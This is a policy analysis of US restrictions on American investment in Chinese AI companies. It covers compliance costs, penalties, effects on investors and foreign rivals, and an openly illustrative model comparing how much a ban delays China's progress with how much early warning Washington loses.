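Manus had looked cheap next to American makers of coding agents. Interconnected compared its price with Cognition's $4 billion valuation and the $10 billion that Anysphere was rumored to be seeking, and suggested that Manus had accepted a "geopolitical discount" because few American funds would invest in a Chinese start-up. A ban stops American investors from buying at such a discount, but Beijing's order shows that they had good reason to demand one.

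Some Chinese labs have since risen sharply in value. Investors valued Moonshot at $10 billion in January 2026, and by April it was raising money at $18 billion. If Moonshot's models exceeded the computing threshold, Americans could not legally join the January round and missed a paper gain of up to 80% in a few months. Zhipu's gain was much larger, from $7 billion at its January listing to $65 billion in July, but little of that is a cost of the American outbound rules, because they let Americans buy Zhipu's shares on the exchange throughout those months. The rules kept new American investors out only before the listing, and those who already owned private shares could keep them.

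A 2026 deal reportedly valued ByteDance at $350–370 billion, so a 1% stake was worth at least $3.5 billion, more than Americans would probably have invested in all of Chinese AI in a year. The rules could cost investors a few hundred million dollars or many billions, depending largely on whether the restricted start-ups include one that will become similarly valuable, which nobody can know for years. The proposed rules make it more likely that they do, because they would cover young companies that build products on other firms' models.

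Limited partners would bear most of the loss, since they usually receive about four-fifths of a fund's profit. A manager who raises the same amount for American start-ups instead keeps the same yearly fee. Managers who specialize in China can't switch so easily, and they began losing business before the executive order of August 2023. Dollar fundraising for Chinese venture and private equity fell from $48 billion in 2021 to less than half that in 2022, and to $5.7 billion in roughly the first nine months of 2023, according to Preqin figures that Hammond, Kinder and colleagues (2023) reported in the Financial Times.

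### Compliance

The Treasury's July 2024 draft contains its most detailed estimate of what the rules cost investors. The Treasury averaged the hourly cost of a manager and a lawyer, which gave a low estimate of $221 and a high estimate of $290. The table applies those rates to one deal.

| Task | Hours per deal | Cost per deal |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the rules | 10 | $2,210–2,900 |
| Extra background checks and records | 0–40 | $0–11,600 |
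| Preparing and filing a notification | 50 | $11,050–14,500 |
| Total | 60–100 | $13,260–29,000 |

The U.S. Treasury Department first expected 212 deals a year, for a total cost of $2.8–6.1 million. After commenters objected that this was too few, it raised the figure in the final version to 318 deals by 180 investors, which comes to $4.2–9.2 million at the same hours and rates. The 318 figure is a guess based on PitchBook data, which recorded an average of 106 American deals a year in Chinese chips, AI and quantum technology from 2021 to 2023. The department tripled that average to allow for deals missing from the database.

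The filing costs in these totals are probably too high, because the Treasury assumed that investors would report all the deals. Investors have filed about 57 notifications a year, which would cost them $0.6–0.8 million at the Treasury's rates.

The Treasury's estimate of compliance costs may be too low. One commenter put the true cost at ten times that figure or more, which would mean at least $28–61 million a year, but offered no data. Another pointed out that investors must also check deals that turn out to fall outside the rules, and keep the records in case officials ask. The Treasury replied that investors review most deals to some extent anyway. They do usually check a company's ownership and accounts, but few would otherwise ask how many computing operations it used to train its model. The Treasury also says that many investors and lawyers consulted it without filing a notification,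 so more people paid for advice than filed.

Legal work costs proportionally more on small deals. Amidi's Chinese fund invested $92,478 in the robotics company Noematrix, and by the Treasury's estimate the paperwork would have cost 14–31% of that. On a $20 million deal, the same work costs about 0.1%. The Treasury's estimate counts only work on particular deals, so it omits the ongoing costs of a company with many foreign subsidiaries. Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) says American parent companies should give subsidiaries written policies, train their staff, screen deals before closing and run regular audits. Companies would have to pay for these measures even in a year with no Chinese deals.

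The maximum civil penalty is now $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is larger. Amidi's $200,000 fine was a little over half the maximum. For a $60 million investment like the one Interconnected attributed to Benchmark, the maximum would be $120 million. The proposed rules would keep this formula and drop the language on criminal penalties, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

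The size of the penalties undermines part of the Treasury's reasoning about costs. A commenter warned that some firms would give up lawful deals because of the rules' real or perceived cost. The department called this loss nominal, arguing that an investor would have paid for the extra checks if the abandoned deal had been much better than the alternative. By that argument, an investor loses at most about $29,000 by walking away. But investors also fear being penalized for a mistake. An investor who saw a 2% chance of a $120 million penalty would count that as a $2.4 million cost, and might give up a much better deal to avoid it. Careful inquiry lowers the risk, since the Treasury ordinarily doesn't penalize investors for facts they couldn't reasonably have found out.

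For AI, the proposed ban would be simpler to apply than the current tiers, because investors would no longer have to count computing operations or ask what each system is for. But they would have to determine whether a company develops AI at all, and many more companies do than fall under the current tiers. Akin expects more administrative work for American investors overall, and the law firm K&L Gates expects limited partners to have more to check as well.

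In July 2024 the Treasury considered covering the whole Chinese AI sector, whatever the technology was for, and decided against it. It estimated that this would have a "significantly greater" economic impact on investors and the US economy than its narrower plan. The 2026 proposal comes close to the option the Treasury rejected. The Treasury's 2024 estimates of a few million dollars are therefore a poor guide to the cost of the proposed ban, most of which would come from lost deals rather than paperwork.

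Uncertainty about the rules also hurts investors. WilmerHale's *Treasury Issues First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026), on the Amidi fine, predicted "only minor changes" when the Treasury carried out the COINS Act, but the Treasury announced its near-total AI ban the same month. A venture fund lasts about ten years, so its managers have to guess which sectors Washington will close before they can sell. The Treasury has eased this problem for limited partners in one respect. Its draft of the current rules protected money they had promised to a fund before August 2023, and after complaints it moved the date to 2 January 2025.

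### Americans who work for foreign firms

The rules apply to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they work. A commenter objected on behalf of Americans employed by companies in third countries. The Treasury Department answered that a narrower definition would make the rules easy to evade.

At present an American at a foreign fund must stay out of the fund's decisions on prohibited deals. Rhodium Group reports that the proposed rules would also require American executives at foreign companies to notify the Treasury personally of any reportable deal they direct. For example, an American on the investment committee of a Singapore fund that buys into a Shanghai chip testing and assembly company would have to send the Treasury details of the purchase, which the fund may regard as confidential. The fund's other partners would have no such duty, and some employers may decide it is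 easier not to have an American on the committee.

Rhodium Group sees a risk that the rules will make Americans a liability to their employers. Nobody has counted the jobs or promotions lost this way. The losses would affect a fairly small group, mainly senior people in Asian finance, but could be large for each of them.

### Firms that split in two

Sequoia and GGV Capital separated from their Chinese businesses. According to Interconnected, scrutiny from the US government forced all the major venture firms working in both the US and China to split completely and use separate names.

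The splits cost the American firms their share of profits on new Chinese deals and the savings from a common back office. The American partners also lost easy access to colleagues who saw Chinese start-ups every day, which may matter when they judge American companies with Chinese competitors. There are no public figures for what the splits cost, and the Treasury's estimates cover only the cost of understanding the rules, checking deals and filing reports.

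The restrictions' share of this cost is debatable. No rule required Sequoia and GGV to split in 2023, and the current rules took effect about a year and a half later. The firms could have waited and kept Chinese investments unrelated to AI, chips or quantum technology. But the splits were partly a response to American policy, since a congressional committee was investigating American venture firms and the president was about to order new limits. Beijing's crackdown had also made the Chinese business much less profitable.

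A manager who wants both American and foreign money can raise two funds side by side and keep the American one out of restricted deals, but must then pay for two sets of accounts, auditors and lawyers. The current rules give foreign managers a reason to do this, because they can more easily promise American limited partners that their money won't pay for restricted deals if it sits in a separate fund. American managers gain little, because they must also keep any foreign fund they advise out of prohibited deals. Dechert notes that the proposed rules also address structures that obscure an American's role.

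### Foreign rivals

In 2023 the National Venture Capital Association, which represents more than 400 American venture firms, told the Treasury that the department's planned investment restrictions would help foreign competitors. Lawyers read the plans as allowing an American pension fund to finance a Chinese AI company through a Chinese or European manager, but not allowing an American manager to make the same investment. The association asked for an exemption for managers who took no large or controlling stake. Without one, it argued, much of the same American money would still reach those Chinese companies, and American managers would lose their understanding of the market.

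The Treasury chose to restrict limited partners too, through the $2 million limit and the binding promise. This closed most of the gap, because foreign managers can no longer freely use American pension money for prohibited AI deals. But a foreign rival with Gulf or Asian backers can still make those deals, so it can offer investors a fund that includes Chinese AI companies American managers are barred from backing.

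It is harder to show that such rivals have replaced American investors. The Treasury Department said in 2024 that it could not determine which countries' investors would do so. The foreign share of Chinese AI deal value has risen since 2023, but the published figures don't separate Americans from other foreigners. The best-known deals suggest most replacements are Chinese. Interconnected expected the rest of the Manus round to come from three earlier backers, HongShan, Tencent and the Chinese venture firm ZhenFund, and DeepSeek's main outside investors were also Chinese. European funds don't appear among the leading investors in either company.

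Beijing's reported instruction to Moonshot and other labs in April 2026 singled out American capital, which has also given other foreign investors an advantage. Even if Washington dropped its rules, an American fund might lose a place in Moonshot's next funding round to a fund from Abu Dhabi.

Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar restrictions, partly to deal with complaints about unequal treatment. If they did, American funds would be better able to compete, and Chinese firms would have fewer substitutes for American money. The Gulf states and Singapore have less reason to agree than close military allies do, and their investors are the most likely to replace American ones.

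### Technology companies

Companies that invest in Chinese start-ups often want customers and market knowledge more than a financial return. Qualcomm Ventures and Intel Capital were among the most active American investors in Chinese AI before 2022. If Qualcomm can't own part of a Shanghai robot maker, it may take longer to learn which chips the company wants, and a rival such as Taiwan's MediaTek could invest instead. A commenter asked the Treasury to include lost revenue, market access and research spending in the costs of the rules. The department declined, again because any estimate would be speculative.

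Joint ventures and new operations in China also count as covered deals. The current rules let an American parent keep funding listed work that a subsidiary was already doing on 2 January 2025, but not new listed work. The Treasury Department rejected a commenter's proposal to exempt all transfers to wholly owned subsidiaries because companies could then use existing subsidiaries to enter new fields. This limit matters more under the proposed definition of AI development. If the final rules keep it, an American carmaker probably couldn't fund its Shanghai subsidiary to start writing driver-assistance software for Chinese roads.

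The restrictions affect research contracts less than equity investments. An American company can generally still pay a Chinese lab for a study or license its technology, subject to export controls, but it can't take shares in return.

The buyout exception mainly helps buyers of companies that have left China or can leave. A business incorporated or run in China remains a covered foreign person whoever owns it, so a buyer couldn't purchase an AI start-up in Hangzhou and leave it there. In the Manus case, Beijing's order did more damage to Meta's plans than any American rule did.

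### The quarrel among investors

Benchmark's investment in Manus divided Silicon Valley. Republican senators portrayed it as helping the Chinese government, and some rival venture capitalists called it irresponsible, according to Bloomberg Law's *Benchmark’s Manus Deal Sparks Backlash Over Chinese AI* (2025). "You're just investing into your enemy," said Delian Asparouhov, a partner at the venture firm Founders Fund, who compared the deal to funding the Russian space program in 1972. Washington and Moscow did agree that year to fly the joint mission that became Apollo–Soyuz, but each side paid for its own spacecraft, so the mission didn't involve the kind of funding he objected to.

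The newsletter Interconnected defended Benchmark on financial grounds. It argued that early-stage investors lose everything on many companies, that a loss caused by politics costs no more than one caused by a bad product, and that missing the next ByteDance would cost far more. The newsletter linked this reasoning to former Benchmark partner Bill Gurley's account of why the firm had backed Webvan, an online grocer that collapsed in the dot-com bust. It also said that many of Benchmark's critics were venture firms in name only and behaved like Washington lobbyists.

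This shows the investment made sense for Benchmark, but it doesn't rebut Asparouhov's argument. If American money helps a Chinese firm whose technology reaches China's army, the harm falls on people with no stake in Benchmark's fund. However, Asparouhov assumed Manus was part of a race between the two governments. Manus was a consumer product that planned trips, and its founders moved the company to Singapore. His argument would be stronger against an investment in a chip designer.

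Other investors make a narrower complaint. An American fund manager told Hammond and colleagues in 2023 that the public wrongly believed venture capital was funding Chinese breakthroughs, when his firm backed "consumer start-ups and food delivery". But investors can't count on consumer companies staying out of advanced AI. Meituan, China's best-known food delivery company, has since trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on Chinese chips.

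### How supporters answer

Supporters of the restrictions can argue that the measured costs are tiny. Even the commenter's tenfold figure of $61 million is about 0.03% of what American AI firms raised in 2025. Supporters can also argue that investors brought some of the losses on themselves by staying in China after the 2021 crackdown showed how quickly Beijing could destroy a company's value. That criticism is fair to funds that bought late, but less fair to a pension fund that committed its money in 2018.

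Supporters of the restrictions mainly argue that security is worth the cost. Eric Sayers, a security specialist at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, told Hammond and colleagues that China hawks would regard even a burdensome process as "an acceptable cost" for limiting the Chinese army's long-term strength. *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the 2026 proposal as a way to keep adversaries from using American investment to develop threatening technologies. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on financial institutions, also wanted to end the "unlimited green light" for investors, but he warned against a clunky process that would freeze cross-border investment.

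The Treasury reached a similar verdict in July 2024, when it expected the security benefits to outweigh the costs of compliance. It called those benefits hard to quantify, and it counted only compliance, the smallest part of the cost, because forgone returns were speculative. That may have been reasonable for rules that affected a few hundred deals a year and left most Chinese AI firms open to American investors, but it is a weak basis for banning investment in nearly all of those firms.

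## Weighing delay against lost insight

The Treasury's 2024 comparison of benefits and costs did not count the information about China that officials might lose. One rough way to include it is to measure both the benefit and the loss in months. A ban may make China reach an AI capability later, but Washington may also find out about that capability later.

Nobody has measured most of the inputs for this comparison, so the numbers below are invented. They show how the calculation works and which inputs the result depends on, but they aren't estimates of the rules' effects.

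### Both sides in months

The delay from lost money is

delay = American share × (1 − replacement) × response × period

The American share is the part of Chinese AI funding that Americans would provide if the rules allowed it. Replacement means the same as in the formula for net denial. The response measures how strongly progress depends on funding. If the response is 0.3, a 1% cut in funding slows progress by 0.3%. The period is how long the ban has been in force.

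Suppose Americans would otherwise provide 10% of Chinese AI firms' funding, and other investors replace 80% of that. The firms then lose 10% × 20%, or 2%, of their funding. If each 1% loss of funding slows progress by 0.3%, progress slows by 0.6%. Over 24 months, this adds up to a delay of 0.144 months, or about four days.

The estimate should count lost know-how separately, because Chinese funds can replace American money more easily than American introductions to foreign customers. If losing American advice, contacts and endorsements slows Chinese AI by 1%, that adds 1% of 24 months, or 0.24 months, bringing the total delay to 0.384 months, or nearly 12 days.

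The other side of the comparison is

lost warning = chance × months of earlier notice

For an American investor to give the government early warning about Chinese AI, the investor must hear something important, hear it before officials learn it elsewhere, be willing and able to pass it on, and reach someone in government who will use it. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 40%, 50% and 50%, the chance of all four is 5%. If the news would have come three months early, the ban reduces the expected warning by 5% × 3 months, or 0.15 months.

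With these inputs, the delay from lost money (0.144 months) and the lost warning (0.15 months) are almost equal. Adding the know-how term makes the total delay exceed the lost warning by about a week.

### The break-even chance

The chance is the hardest input to estimate, so it helps to ask how high it would have to be for the two sides to balance:

break-even chance = delay ÷ months of earlier notice

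The break-even chance is 0.144 ÷ 3, or 4.8%, without the know-how term and 0.384 ÷ 3, or 12.8%, with it. Someone who thinks American know-how makes no difference should therefore oppose the ban if they put the chance above about one in twenty, while someone who accepts the 1% slowdown should oppose it only above about one in eight.

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as they were.

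| Changed input | Delay (months) | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.384 | 12.8% |
| American share 30%, not 10% | 0.672 | 22.4% |
| Replacement 50%, not 80% | 0.600 | 20.0% |
| Replacement 100% | 0.240 | 8.0% |
| Response 0.1, not 0.3 | 0.288 | 9.6% |
| Know-how slowdown 0.3%, not 1% | 0.216 | 7.2% |
| No know-how slowdown | 0.144 | 4.8% |
| One month of notice, not three | 0.384 | 38.4% |
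| Nine months of notice | 0.384 | 4.3% |

If the chance is 5%, only removing the know-how slowdown or raising the notice to nine months flips the answer in favor of openness. No change to the money inputs flips it, because the know-how term alone (0.24 months) is larger than the lost warning (0.15 months). So the result depends mostly on know-how, the chance and the length of notice, which have the least evidence. Researchers know more about the money, which matters less here unless replacement is far lower than it appears. If Americans would have supplied 30% of the funding and nobody replaced any of it, lost money alone would delay China by more than two months.

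The 1% figure for the know-how slowdown is probably too high because it applies to all of Chinese AI, while American investors would advise only some of the firms. If those firms account for a tenth of the industry's progress, they would have to slow by 10% to slow the whole industry by 1%. The airline study's 3% rise in patents is a rough guide to how much they would slow, though it leaves out the investors' existing help and the help a Chinese replacement would give. A 3% slowdown in a tenth of the industry would slow the whole industry by 0.3%, which gives the table's break-even chance of 7.2%.

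### What the months leave out

The value of a month of warning, compared with a month of delay, depends on whether there is time to act on it. If officials learn three months early that a Chinese lab's next model can find flaws in widely used software, and software makers can fix the worst flaws in that time, the warning may be worth more than a three-month delay that nobody knew to use for repairs. But three months' notice of a better drone guidance system may be worth little if a defense takes three years to build. The break-even chance is 12.8% if a month of warning is worth a month of delay, 6.4% if it is worth two months, and 25.6% if it is worth half a month.

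Averages also hide rare cases that matter a great deal. An average delay of 12 days could mean that every Chinese capability arrives 12 days late, or that one capability has a 1-in-50 chance of arriving 19 months late and otherwise arrives on time. The second possibility matters much more if the capability is a weapon and a war comes within those 19 months. Scissors (2024) relied on cases like this in *Funding Your Opponent's Technology Is Not Competing*, writing that truly curbing American support for high-risk Chinese activities might save whole industries or reduce American war casualties, benefits that "swamp any conceivable regulatory cost" to the government.

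But he was comparing those benefits with the cost of running the program, and a missed warning can also be disastrous. An average loss of 0.15 months could be a 1-in-200 chance of learning about something decisive 30 months late. If Beijing already knows that a company's technology is decisive, it will fund the company, and American officials will probably be watching it. An American investor is therefore likely to make a decisive difference, as a backer or a source, only at an obscure start-up.

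Rebuilding investors' contacts also takes longer than repealing a rule. Suppose Washington lifts the ban after two years and investors' sources in China then recover steadily over the next four. Washington would lose the equivalent of four years of warning in return for two years of delay. If there is one chance of useful warning every two years, the lost warning doubles to 0.30 months, and the break-even chance falls to 6.4%. But Chinese founders would lose the same contacts, and if the know-how slowdown faded just as gradually, the total delay would rise to 0.624 months and the break-even chance would be 10.4%. The slow recovery would then be a weaker argument against a ban than it first appears, unless Beijing kept American investors out after the repeal. In that case, the loss of both warning and know-how could be permanent.

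The comparison also omits the cost to American investors. To include it, a policymaker would have to decide how many dollars a month of delay is worth.

### What each policy changes

The same inputs can be used to compare policies, because each one changes some of them and leaves others alone.

| Policy | Delay | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on nearly all private AI deals (the proposed rules) | Applies to all new private deals | Investors make no new contacts through such deals |
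| Tiers (the current rules) | Applies only to the banned tier | Investors keep access to other firms and report some deals |
| Reports only | None, unless investors give up deals to avoid reporting | More of what investors know reaches officials |
| Permission in return for information | Applies to refused deals | Officials set the terms for what approved investors must report |
| Ban on named firms | Starts only after a firm is named | Investors keep access to every other firm |
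| Joint action with allies | Rises, because fewer foreigners replace Americans | Allied investors lose access too |

The proposed ban and the current tiers treat the largest labs alike, so they differ in how they treat smaller firms. If the newly banned deals would have supplied 2% of Chinese AI funding, losing that money would delay China by less than a day over two years, assuming 80% replacement and a response of 0.3. Small start-ups may find American money harder to replace, but even if others replaced only 40% of it, the delay would be under three days. The loss of know-how and warning would also be smaller, though not necessarily in proportion.

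Tiers let officials ban investment where they care most about delay and keep access where they care more about learning. This works only if the thresholds separate the two groups of firms reasonably well, which the Treasury now doubts. Congress seems to have been content with the existing framework when it passed the COINS Act. Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025) notes that early drafts relied on older definitions and nearly all the later changes appear intended to match the current rules.

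### Reports only: the Senate's 2023 plan

A rule that only requires reports lets money and know-how continue to reach foreign AI firms, so it causes little or no delay. It can still make officials more likely to learn what investors know.

On 25 July 2023 the Senate voted 91–6 to add such a rule, the Outbound Investment Transparency Act, to the annual defense bill. Its sponsors were Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Texas Republican. The Washington Examiner's *Senate mostly unified on China provisions despite NDAA fights* lists the opponents as five Republicans, including Rand Paul and Mike Lee, and the independent Kyrsten Sinema.

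The amendment covered China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and six fields: advanced chips, AI, quantum technology, hypersonics, satellite communications, and networked laser scanners with both civilian and military uses. Investors would have had to notify the Treasury 14 days before or after a deal, depending on the facts, according to Mayer Brown's *Outbound Transaction Notification Regime* (2023). The government could not have blocked or changed any deal. The amendment was broader than the current rules in one respect. CSIS's *Insight into the Senate's Outbound Investment Mechanism* explains that it would have covered passive investments, such as shares bought on a stock exchange, and joint research that transfers intellectual property.

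Proposals to let a government committee reject investments had been failing since 2018, which is partly why the sponsors settled for requiring reports. Cornyn said the measure would "increase the visibility of these investments" and help the government evaluate national security (Office of Senator John Cornyn, *Cornyn, Casey Outbound Investment Amendment Passes Senate*, 2023). Casey told the Senate that this information would allow the country to begin to take control of its economic future. In *Senate Defense Bill Amendments Would Increase Scrutiny of Capital Flows*, the American Action Forum urged Congress to be cautious about regulating capital. It called the measure less restrictive than a review committee but noted that its backers seemed to intend it as a first step.

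Axios' *Senate imposes new rules on outbound investments into China* (2023) contrasted the amendment, which covered only notification, with the stronger executive order that President Biden was about to issue. The final defense law did not include the amendment.

If a duty to report made investors in the worked example certain to pass on what they knew, instead of 50% likely, the chance of a useful warning would double to 10%. Officials would then gain 0.15 months of warning compared with having no rule. The flat ban adds 0.384 months of delay and loses 0.15 months of warning, a net gain of 0.234 months over having no rule. The ban is still better, but by less than three days, and a small change to almost any input could reverse the order.

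A real reporting rule would probably not double the chance, since investors file early and the Treasury's current form asks mostly about ownership. The CSIS analysis also warned that even a duty to report would have a "chilling effect" on investors. If so, the rule would cause some delay and some loss of warning.

Officials could also get information about Chinese AI from people other than investors. Holland & Knight reports that the Trump administration is considering requiring American companies to publicly disclose their use of Chinese AI models. Under such a rule, officials could see which models these companies rely on and ask the companies about the models' strengths and faults. Investors would then less often be the first to report such information, though the rule would reveal nothing about a lab's plans.

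### Permission in return for information

Under another design, officials would review each deal and could approve it on conditions. They might let an American fund buy 10% of a Shanghai robot maker if the fund reported every year on the company's customers, product plans and military contracts. The 2023 National Critical Capabilities Defense Act would have set up a committee with a similar role. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), it would have reviewed certain investments in countries of concern and could have regulated or prohibited them.

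If officials refuse half the deals, the delay falls by half, to 0.192 months. On the approved deals, the required reports raise the chance of useful warning from 5% to 15%. The expected warning is half of 15% × 3 months, or 0.225 months, compared with 0.15 with no rule. The net gain is 0.267 months, slightly more than the flat ban's 0.234. The advantage would be larger if officials were good at picking out the deals most likely to help the Chinese army.

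The design depends on Chinese companies accepting an investor who must report on them to Washington. A company with army contracts would refuse, and those are the contracts officials most want to know about. The firms that accepted would tend to have the least to hide. Chinese data and espionage laws could also make it dangerous for managers to supply the information, and Beijing could withhold its approval. If every company refused, the design would have the same effect as a flat ban.

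Reviewing each deal also takes staff. Scissors thinks a committee reviewing outbound investment would be smaller and simpler than the one that screens foreign purchases in the United States, since it would not have to protect sensitive data or land. The Treasury estimated that the current rules would cover 318 deals a year, which a committee could plausibly handle. It would have much more to do if it reviewed every investment in a Chinese company with an AI product.

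### Sectors or named firms

Congress could ban investment in a whole sector, as the proposed rules do for AI, or only in particular firms. Most speakers at a February 2024 panel at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research group, favored sector bans, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Sector-Based Outbound Investment Bans Preferable to Individual Sanctions, Experts Say*.

Scissors, who works at the institute, said that a sector ban needs little bureaucracy if the Treasury defines the sector well. Burack, of the Heritage Foundation, called sanctions on individual firms "inherently backwards looking", because they punish a company after it has developed the technology. Ivan Kanapathy, a former National Security Council official, thought the Treasury was too slow to keep a list of firms current. He said it had not updated its list of Chinese military companies, which restricts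 some investment, since 2021.

Slow listing shortens the period in the delay formula. If the government takes 12 months to name a firm that has been raising American money, a two-year program cuts off that money for only one year. The firm also keeps the cash and advice it received before then. Scissors testified that the Chinese state would move assets from a sanctioned company to others, which is another reason to expect little delay.

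The argument for naming firms is that the ban then covers fewer harmless companies, so investors keep more of their access. McHenry argued that existing sanctions and export controls were enough to deal with Chinese military and technology companies. Congress has kept some of this approach. According to Latham & Watkins, the law that contains the COINS Act includes language aimed at those knowingly engaged in "significant operations" in China's defense or surveillance technology sectors. If the Treasury creates its proposed public database of covered firms, it too will have to keep a list up to date.

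Scissors's version of a sector ban is narrower than the Treasury's. He would begin with a consensus list of four or five critical industries and let officials add or remove some after two or three years. He would start the bans cautiously, because investors will look for ways around a new kind of rule. The Treasury's definition of AI covers both customer service software and targeting systems, so a ban on the whole sector gives up access to many firms whose delay does nothing for American security. Banning only a short list of military or surveillance uses would give up less access, but the Treasury's doubts about sorting firms by use would apply to that list too.

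Scissors would go further than the Treasury on listed shares. Americans held about $910 billion of securities from mainland China and Hong Kong at the end of 2022, compared with $215 billion of direct investment (new operations and large stakes). He thinks officials should at least know which sectors the money in securities supports. He has a better case for collecting that data than for a ban, which would do little to slow China or reduce American insight because buying listed shares brings companies little cash and gives ordinary buyers no private access to them.

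### Acting with allies

If other governments adopted similar rules, fewer foreign investors could take the Americans' place, which would lower replacement in the delay formula. Suppose others replace 80% of the American money, with Chinese investors supplying 65 percentage points and investors from third countries 15. If every other country joined the ban, replacement would fall to 65%, and the delay from lost money would rise from 0.144 to 0.252 months, or by about three days. No alliance could reduce the Chinese share. Each ally would also lose the insight its own investors gain, some of which it might have shared with Washington.

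The likeliest foreign replacements come from the Gulf and Southeast Asia, so the allies who are easiest to persuade may matter least.

European governments have moved more slowly than Washington. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2025/63 of 15 January 2025 on reviewing outbound investments* called for the EU's 27 members to review their companies' investments outside the EU in chips, AI and quantum technology, but it is not binding. Reuters described the review as a 15-month risk assessment that could lead to protective measures. It covered investments made since the start of 2021, before the US rules existed. Members were to report on their progress in July 2025 and in full by 30 June 2026.

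EU member states sent their interim reports on outbound investment on time, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). The Commission appears to have published no findings from either round. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Strengthening EU economic security* (2025) listed these reviews among the EU's security tools, alongside export controls and the screening of inbound investment. Cleary Gottlieb, in *The EU Commission Urges Member States to Review Outbound Investments* (2025), expected no policy decision before the second half of 2026, and the EU has announced no ban or screening system for outbound investment.

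In a resolution of 16 June 2026, two weeks before the full reports were due, members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a screening framework "as soon as possible". The European Parliament's *Role of trade in strengthening the EU's economic security* (2026) calls for a targeted approach based on evidence and limited to well-defined risks. It also names licensing, contract manufacturing and the relocation of research as ways for know-how to leave, none of which requires buying shares.

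The European exercise could still give researchers a first estimate of how far other foreign investors have replaced Americans in Chinese AI, which the American debate lacks. The Commission would need to publish how much Europeans have invested since 2021 and whether the amount rose as Americans left. However, each member state gathered its own data, so the figures may not be comparable.

### Which inputs the two sides dispute

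Supporters of strong restrictions base their case mostly on know-how and how much it speeds progress. In a November 2025 letter to congressional leaders, published by the advocacy group FDD Action (2025), 22 signers wrote that American investors had supplied "capital and expertise" to leading Chinese firms and had accelerated China's progress in AI chips and robotics. The signers included Singleton, Burack, Oren Cass of American Compass and David Feith, a former National Security Council official. They asked Congress for strong restrictions without specifying tiers or a flat ban. They cited billions of dollars of investment but did not say how much of it other investors would have replaced.

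Paul Rosen, then the Treasury's assistant secretary for investment security, made a similar argument for a narrower policy when he presented the current rules in 2024. Capacity Media's *US Treasury Department restricts US investments in Chinese AI, chips* quotes him stressing the managerial help and talent networks that often come with American money. He was defending the tiers, so people can agree that know-how matters and still disagree about how many firms a ban should cover.

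Critics who question the value of any ban tend to argue that other investors would replace American ones. Chorzempa thought money was largely interchangeable. Arnold, in his 2021 testimony for CSET, wanted any restrictions to be multilateral and better informed, and expected the United States to gain more by strengthening its own workforce. The CSIS analysis describes the same dispute inside the Biden administration in 2023. National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan's side wanted a robust order, while the Commerce and Treasury departments argued that American firms would lose access to China and Asian and European firms would not. The Semiconductor Industry Association also opposed the United States acting alone, though on chip sales rather than investment.

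Supporters of restriction also say it would improve visibility. The letter's signers said that restrictions would create transparency, and Singleton told the Associated Press that the 2026 proposal shows markets Washington is "tracking where U.S. capital is flowing". Under the proposal, Washington would track some chip deals, but a ban would replace most tracking of AI deals.

At the 2024 panel, Scissors dismissed complaints that investors can't tell whom they are funding. He said financial firms work hard to know their counterparties and resist oversight because oversight would show how much they know. If he is right, a ban would be easier to obey, but investors would also have more to tell officials. That would raise the first of the four chances that make up the 5%.

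McHenry's case for openness depends on the combined chance. With the worked example's inputs, including the know-how term, that chance would have to exceed about one in eight for his case to hold. The compulsory reports he opposed in 2023 might have raised the chance.
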